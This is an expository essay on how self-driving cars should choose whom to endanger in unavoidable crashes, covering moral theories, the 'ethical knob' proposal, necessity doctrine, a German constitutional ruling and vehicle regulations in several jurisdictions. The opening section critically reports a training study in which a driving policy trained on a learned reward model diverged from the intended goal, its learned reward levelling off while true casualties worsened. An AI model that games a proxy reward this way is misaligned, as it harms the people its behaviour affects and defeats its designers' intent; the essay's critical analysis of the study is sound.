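In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to teach ethics to software using human preferences. Their program takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. The team wrote 200 scenarios and described each to the program as a list of forty numbers, including the number of pedestrians on each path. A rulebook defined the "utilitarian" answer as the movement with the fewest pedestrian casualties. That answer was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, keep course in 60 and swerve right in 40.

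Two college students who had never studied ethical theory then looked at pairs of movements and picked the more ethical one. The researchers trained a second program, a reward model, to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the reward model's scores for the two movements. If the scores are equal, each movement has an even chance of winning. If A scores two points higher, it should win about 88 per cent of the time. The driving program then learned by trial and error to earn high rewards. The reward model supplied 70 per cent of the reward, and fixed safety terms supplied the other 30 per cent.

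The trained program's choices matched the casualty-minimising rule in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the researchers removed the human preferences and trained it directly on a reward they had designed, agreement peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned these preferences.

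There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The program trained on preferences never chose to swerve left, which was the most common correct answer under the rule (half of the 200 scenarios), but it did swerve right. Raters who dislike steering at people or admire self-sacrifice should object to both directions. Unless the scenarios on the left differed systematically, training more likely went wrong. The researchers' curves support this explanation. The learned reward levelled off while the true casualty score kept getting worse, which they describe as the reward model overfitting to noise. Inaction and self-sacrifice are also different preferences. In the barrier example, inaction means staying in the lane and self-sacrifice means hitting the barrier.

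The 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve, not a test result, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42.5 per cent. It is also less impressive than it sounds, because the program's inputs included the number of pedestrians on each path. A single line of code that picked the smallest of these three numbers would have followed the rule every time.

The researchers acknowledge that two raters cannot represent humanity and that they did not record how closely the people applying the rulebook agreed. A better test would use many more raters and show each scenario again in mirror image. If the program still did not swerve left, the cause would be its training rather than anyone's moral views.

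The study also has a "Kantian" rule, which is to keep course in all 200 scenarios. A program can follow it without any information about the road, and the researchers use it only to check that their training works. The rule hardly reflects Kant's view. Kant forbids treating people merely as means, and a car that swerves into an empty lane to avoid pedestrians uses nobody, but under this rule it would hit them. The researchers present keeping course as a universal duty, but everyone could equally adopt a policy of steering into empty space. Even when the other lane is occupied, Kant's readers disagree about whether one may turn a trolley towards one person to save five.

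They also wrote a second Kantian rule, which is off by default. It subtracts 100 points whenever the car swerves and hits a pedestrian, on the grounds that the car would be using that person. By Thomson's test, the car usually wouldn't be using the pedestrian, since the people ahead would be just as safe if the other lane were empty. The penalty is therefore closer to a ban on steering at people. The two rules also give different results in the barrier example, because the first forbids hitting the barrier and the second, which counts only pedestrians, allows it.

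### Hedging between theories

An engineer who can't decide between these rules might use several at once. In 2017 Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed that programmers who are unsure which moral theory is true should weight each theory by their confidence in it. The calculation looks like an expected value, with confidence in theories in place of the probabilities of outcomes:

cost = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + …

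where c₁ is the programmer's confidence in the first theory and k₁ is how bad the act is according to that theory. This is more attractive than simply following the theory she finds likeliest. If she is 51 per cent sure that only the number of deaths matters, and 49 per cent sure that running down a bystander is a grave wrong, it seems reckless to ignore the 49 per cent.

The difficulty is that the theories do not share a scale. Suppose the engineer is 99 per cent confident in minimising expected deaths and 1 per cent confident in a constraint that makes a bystander's death a hundred times as bad. The expected badness of steering onto the pavement is then 0.99 × 0.35 + 0.01 × 35, or about 0.70, compared with 0.40 for hitting the barrier, so the car hits the barrier. The theory she almost entirely rejects determines the choice because its numbers are large. An absolute prohibition, with an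 infinite weight, would determine it however little she believed in it.

She could stop this by rescaling, so that each theory gives 0 to the best movement available and 1 to the worst. This table does so for the three rules from the example, treating the ban as a weight of a hundred:

| | Brake | Pavement | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Highest individual risk | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
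| Constraint | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If she has equal confidence in all three theories, the car brakes. Without rescaling, it would drive into the barrier.

Rescaling also allows an option that nobody would choose to change the car's decision. For example, a fourth movement, steering into a lamp post, might give the passenger a 0.60 chance of death. Nobody would choose it, because the barrier is better for the passenger and no worse for anyone else. But including it stretches the scale for the highest individual risk, which makes the barrier look less bad by comparison. The barrier's average falls to 0.18 while braking stays at 0.34, so the car switches from braking to the barrier and endangers a different person.

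Voting avoids scales, since each theory only has to rank the movements. Here each theory ranks a different movement first, so a simple vote is a three-way tie. Comparing the movements in pairs doesn't help, because each one loses to another. The pavement beats the barrier, braking beats the pavement, and the barrier beats braking, each by two theories to one.

Even if philosophers agreed on a common scale, the calculation would still need figures for how confident to be in each theory. The programmer, the passenger and the bystander would probably give different figures, and the bystander's are the hardest to obtain because nobody knows who the bystander is until the car is heading towards them.

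## Who may choose the rule, and what the law says

Nobody can ask a bystander how much weight a car should give her life, so someone else has to decide. At present this is usually the company that builds the car. It understands its software better than any outsider does, and it must program the planning software to do something before it can sell the car.

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, gave an interview to the magazine *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show. According to Fortune (2016), he advised, "Save the one in the car," and said that if the company's future cars could save either their occupants or pedestrians, but not both, they would save their occupants.

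His reason was certainty. He was describing a crash in which the engineers know only that they can prevent one death, and a manufacturer does know more about its own seat belts and airbags than about what will happen to a stranger in the road. But the more certain rescue isn't always better. A 60 per cent chance of saving two pedestrians saves 1.2 lives on average, compared with one life for the passenger. And since a car nearly always has more information about the people inside it, a preference for certainty would put them first in most crashes.

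About a week later the company disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, Mercedes's parent company at the time. Daimler said that von Hugo had been misquoted, that no programmer or machine has the right to decide whose life is worth more, and that German law does not permit a decision for one person and against another. It promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. Daimler offered no rule to replace von Hugo's and denied that it had the authority to make one.

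Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, suggests that the people who were outraged may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes buyers. That would fit the surveys in which people wanted protective cars for themselves and impartial cars for everybody else. The main objection to letting manufacturers choose is that they answer to their customers. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect competition to push companies towards protecting passengers, because passengers decide which car to buy or rent. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, objects on principle that private companies and individuals may not make life-and-death decisions about other people, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake.

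### A dial for the passenger

Contissa and his co-authors, three legal scholars in Bologna, start from that exception. They propose fitting the car with an "ethical knob" that gives the choice to the passenger, whose life often *is* at stake. In its simplest form the knob has three settings. The altruistic setting always sacrifices the passenger to save other people, the egoistic setting always saves the passenger, and the impartial setting counts everyone equally and minimises deaths.

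Real crashes involve probabilities, so they also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Let x be the weight the passenger gives to her own life and 1 − x the weight she gives to a stranger's. If swerving would kill her with probability p, and driving on would kill the stranger with probability q, the car swerves when

x × p < (1 − x) × q

Suppose she sets x at 0.6, which makes her life count one and a half times as much as a stranger's. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.36, and the car swerves. If q is 0.7, the right-hand side falls to 0.28 and the car drives on. An impartial car would swerve in both cases.

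Settings near the selfish end of the knob are alarming. At x = 0.95, the car will take an action certain to kill a pedestrian rather than expose its passenger to a 10 per cent risk of death, and at 0.99 it will do so to avoid a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues think that legislators or courts should set a limit, that a manufacturer whose knob allows illegal settings should share the liability, and that insurers would charge passengers more for selfish settings.

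The philosopher Patrick Lin has called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea", because some people might base their choices on racist ideologies. This is a strong objection to letting people choose any principles they like, but a knob that only balances the passenger against everyone else would not allow racist choices. Nyholm considers a similar compromise, in which everyone must stay within general limits but may choose to be more altruistic than others. He thinks it might also make it easier to hold owners responsible.

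The harder problem is that the passenger uses the knob to decide how much weight the car gives a pedestrian's life, while the pedestrian has no say and never learns the setting. The proposal also suits a private car better than a robotaxi, where passengers would have to choose how selfish the car should be on their behalf before even a ten-minute ride.

### What necessity excuses

The case for the knob is partly legal. In many countries, the defence of necessity protects a person who breaks the criminal law to escape a grave danger that she did not create and cannot otherwise avoid, as long as the harm she does is proportionate. Contissa and colleagues think it could protect a human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians because swerving would have killed him. A programmer who wrote the same behaviour into a car would be in a much worse position, because he chose many deaths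 over one in advance, when his own life was not in danger. A knob gives the choice back to the passenger, who can argue that she was saving her own life.

It is doubtful that a court would accept this. The danger normally has to be present, and a woman who sets the dial before a trip is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues answer that she foresaw the danger when she chose the setting, but her foresight could equally count against her, since she had time to think.

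They also admit that choosing in advance removes another of the driver's defences. A driver who goes straight on into several pedestrians, when he could have steered into one passer-by, can say that he only failed to intervene. Someone who chose the car's response months earlier can't say this. The paper therefore proposes that when the passenger is not at risk, the car should minimise deaths whatever the knob's setting.

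Filippo Santoni de Sio draws a different lesson from the same doctrine in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017). He asks whether the principles courts already apply to emergencies could guide how cars are programmed. In the most famous English case, from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed a dying cabin boy and ate him to stay alive. The court convicted them of murder, but the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. Santoni de Sio argues that the law generally does not allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, so he rejects programming cars simply to minimise deaths.

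Existing law has an advantage over the other candidates, because judges developed it openly over a long time and had no financial interest in selling cars. But it doesn't give one answer. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, permits a person to choose the lesser evil. Its commentary defends a man who breaches a dyke and drowns the people on a farm because that is the only way to save a town. This case is much closer to Switch than the cabin boy's death is.

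Necessity is also partly a doctrine about excuses. A justification shows that an act was right, while an excuse shows that the person should not be punished for a wrong. We excuse people who act in terror because we can't expect better of them, but that reason doesn't help an engineer decide what to build.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that people who choose their own settings will end up worse off by their own standards. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everybody does worse than if all had cooperated. Suppose Ann and Bob share a town's roads, and each sometimes rides in a car and sometimes walks. The numbers in this invented example are each person's yearly chance of dying in a crash dilemma, in millionths:

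| | Bob's car is impartial | Bob's car protects Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's car is impartial** | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 7, Bob 3 |
| **Ann's car protects Ann** | Ann 3, Bob 7 | Ann 6, Bob 6 |

Ann lowers her own risk by choosing a protective car, from 4 to 3 if Bob's car is impartial and from 7 to 6 if his is protective. Bob can reason in the same way, so both choose protective cars and face a risk of 6, when they would have faced 4 if both had chosen impartial ones. Neither can fix this alone, but a law that made every car impartial would leave both of them safer. Gogoll and Müller therefore think that even selfish people should want a mandatory setting.

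The argument depends on people switching roles, such as between driver and pedestrian. Someone who always drives alone and never walks is outnumbered in most dilemmas, so an impartial rule will usually sacrifice her, and she may be safer if every car puts its own occupants first. A uniform rule is also not the only solution, because Ann and Bob would both turn down the protective setting without a ban if insurers charged enough for it.

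If a setting is mandatory, someone must also decide what it should be, and self-interest may not settle that. Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls's idea that we should make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose driving on gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of death, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. Leben's car would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faced would then be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Contissa and colleagues object that people who didn't know which of the four they would be should prefer the car to drive on. Their chance of dying would then be 0.9 ÷ 4, or 0.225, compared with 1.8 ÷ 4, or 0.45, if it swerved. This is a good objection if people should choose the rule without knowing which person they would be, but the same reasoning would also justify a lottery that killed some people to give their organs to others.

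Even if a rule would make everyone safer, whoever noticed this does not automatically have the right to impose it. In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020), Johannes Himmelreich argues that we should not deduce the cars' behaviour from one moral theory, because reasonable people hold different ones, and that surveys cannot settle the matter either. He says we need to ask what makes a decision legitimate for people who will continue to disagree with it. He thinks this question already arises in ordinary traffic, for instance when a car approaches a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. Slowing down protects a few people but delays many, and a company that sets its cars' speed makes that trade-off for a whole city.

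A parliament has a better claim than a company to make such a choice, since pedestrians can vote its members in or out. But a legitimate procedure can still produce an indefensible rule, as when a majority of car owners votes to put car owners first. Some countries let courts strike down indefensible laws that a majority has passed, and a German court has done so in a case that nearly everyone in this debate cites.

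### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed its air force to shoot down a plane if someone intended to use it to kill people on the ground. The country's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule about the armed forces. It also held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and human dignity, because the state would be treating them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation.

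The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway. They said that a life has the same protection however short it will be, and that people on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers would die. They called the idea that passengers consent to the risk of being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". They had no objection on grounds of dignity to shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers, since the attackers could avert the danger at any time by giving up their plan.

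The court wrote that the passengers would die as a means to save others, but by Thomson's test they would not. Shooting down an empty plane would protect the people below just as well, so the passengers' deaths would be a side effect, like the death of the man on the side track in Switch. The court's principle is therefore broader than double effect. It forbids the state to pass a law that permits killing innocent people who cannot escape, whether or not their deaths are the means of saving others. The judges deliberately left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave or carried out an order to shoot anyway.

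Kirchmair thinks it is misleading to compare a law requiring cars to steer at one person to save five with the law the court struck down, though the two look rather similar. Shooting down a plane kills particular people almost certainly, whereas a traffic rule changes probabilities for road users who all face similar risks and don't know in advance which group they will be in. He also cites the Moscow theatre siege case, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted the authorities' use of a dangerous gas because the hostages had a real chance of survival. He concedes that the gas was used partly for the hostages' own benefit, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from a car steering towards them.

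### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the German transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the constitutional court. Its 2017 report contains a list of rules, and four of them bear on crash dilemmas:

- **Rule 2:** protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations.
- **Rule 7:** when a hazard is unavoidable, human life has priority over animals and property.
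- **Rule 8:** genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the specific situation. They "cannot be clearly standardized", and nobody can program them so that the result is ethically beyond question.
- **Rule 9:** a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Nobody may offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

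The commission based Rule 8 on the difference between judging a driver and instructing a machine. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court looking back at the circumstances may decide that he was not culpable. German lawyers had discussed such cases long before Foot. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who cannot stop and will kill somebody whichever way he goes, and Kohler was certain that nobody could punish the motorist for steering. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train and kills three workmen. Both men wanted to know whether to punish someone afterwards. Kirchmair points out that finding a driver not culpable doesn't imply that we should program a car to act as he did.

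Rule 9 is harder to make consistent. Suppose a town has a million road users, and 30 of them die each year in crash dilemmas. If every car steers towards the smaller group, only 20 will die. The commission seems to permit this code when it is described in advance, as general programming that cuts everyone's risk by a third. But it seems to forbid the same code when it is described on the day a car turns towards one woman to spare three men, as offsetting her life against theirs.

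The members noticed the difficulty but could not agree on a solution. Their report says that reducing the number of victims could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user "in equal measure", because the rule would then have been in the interest even of those who later died. The report denies that this makes it permissible to sacrifice one person to save several, but adds that minimising harm may be acceptable when several lives are already in imminent danger.

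The most coherent reading is probably that a car may reduce the number of victims among people who are already in danger, but may not put anyone else in danger. In the imaginary town, the risk to someone who mostly walks on pavements might rise from 2 to 5 in a million while everyone else's falls. The argument from equal benefit fails for her, and the ban on sacrificing uninvolved people protects her. But this reading needs a definition of who is already in danger. For example, the people to the left and right of Kohler's motorist are in danger only because he might steer towards them.

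### From the rules to the statute

Germany then wrote some of this into law. According to the government's bill, European approval rules still assumed that every vehicle had a driver. The resulting act of July 2021 requires self-driving vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

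Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims but did not require cars to save the greater number, so the statute contains no rule for choosing between one person and five.

A 2022 regulation added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", which remains in the version amended in May 2026 and reproduced by Verkehrslexikon. A car must avoid collisions if it can do so by emergency braking, or by an evasive manoeuvre that endangers nobody. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it may not prioritise the occupants over those people. Von Hugo's policy and an ethical knob turned towards egoism would both break this rule. An altruistic setting apparently would not, because the wording protects only the people outside the car.

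The car in the earlier example can brake and hit two pedestrians (0.60 expected deaths), swerve towards a bystander on the pavement (0.35), or drive its passenger into a barrier (0.40). German law forbids the company to rule out the barrier merely because its customer would die, or to give preference to the younger pedestrian. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving, but the commission's protection of uninvolved people and the 2006 judgment weigh heavily against it. A company that chose either braking or the barrier would have a reasonable defence.

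### Rules elsewhere

In 2020 the European Commission's expert group also declined to solve dilemmas one by one. It thought a car would have difficulty detecting when ordinary risk reduction had become a dilemma, and recommended involving the public. In 2022 the European Union adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Much like the German provisions, these forbid weighting people by personal characteristics or putting people inside the car ahead of those outside it. Under the rules, the car's strategy should also take account of how vulnerable different road users are. Kirchmair notes that the rules also require the car to "minimise risks", which might or might not include steering towards a smaller group.

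Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard instead. Ministers must issue safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The standard helps in deciding how fast to pass a school, because we know roughly what a careful driver does there, but it helps little in a crash dilemma, because driving tests don't cover whom to hit.

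In 2020, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 157 for cars that steer themselves within their lane on motorways. Such a car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, but this requirement doesn't cover cases where it can't. UN negotiators scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for adoption in 2026, based on audits and evidence that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

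The United States has the fewest rules on crash dilemmas. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards and do not need European-style approval before selling them. Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law addressed crash dilemmas. Arizona's 2021 law, for instance, requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if its system fails. In 2025 the federal road safety agency simplified its crash-reporting rules and widened exemptions for unconventional vehicles, but neither change addresses whom a car should endanger. American companies therefore face legal pressure mostly after a crash, through investigations, recalls and lawsuits.

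None of these rules prescribes which people a car should endanger when it can't spare everyone. The German and European rules forbid some choices, and the British and UN rules set a general level of safety.

### Should anyone write the rule down?

Kirchmair thinks this silence is a mistake because it leaves the decision to the companies. He argues that the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids programming cars to save the greater number, but that the state's duty to protect life may well favour doing so. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* considers personal settings, mandatory settings and no settings at all. It argues against the first two on both deontological and utilitarian grounds and defends the third, although a car without any settings will still take some path.

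A detailed rule still calls for caution. A law that said "take the path with the lowest expected harm" would look exact, but its results would depend on guesses about probabilities.

A detailed rule can also single out groups without naming them. Noah Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmet makes that rider more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will aim at him, which punishes him for being careful. The same calculation would steer cars away from frail people and towards sturdy ones. German law forbids weighing people by personal characteristics, but European rules also require cars to consider vulnerability, and it isn't obvious how a car could fully obey both. It seems fair to count a cyclist as more vulnerable than a van driver because of what she is riding, but an old man is more vulnerable than a young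 one because of his age, which is a personal characteristic.

The other worry is that a law would settle the question too early. Nyholm expects people's attitudes to change as they gain experience with the cars. He also reports John Harris's view that decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation. This worry supports giving a rule an expiry date, or starting with the parts that are widely agreed on, but it is a poor reason to wait for complete agreement while companies put more cars on the road.

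These objections apply more to formulas than to prohibitions. Rules such as "Do not weigh people by age" and "Do not put your passengers before everyone else" don't require a car to calculate probabilities, and a regulator can test for violations in simulation. A ban on steering at people who are not part of the traffic would be a reasonable third rule, though it would need a definition of "part of the traffic" that a car can apply. For the remaining choices, the law could require each company to state in advance what its cars will do and why. Companies might still choose differently, so this would be less consistent than a single mandatory setting.

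Making the rule public would at least open it to challenge. The German aviation law was explicit, so people who might one day be passengers could challenge it in court before anyone had shot down a plane. If a company secretly gives its passengers' lives one and a half times the weight of other people's, a pedestrian's family can't object until after the crash, and then only if an expert witness finds the number in the code.
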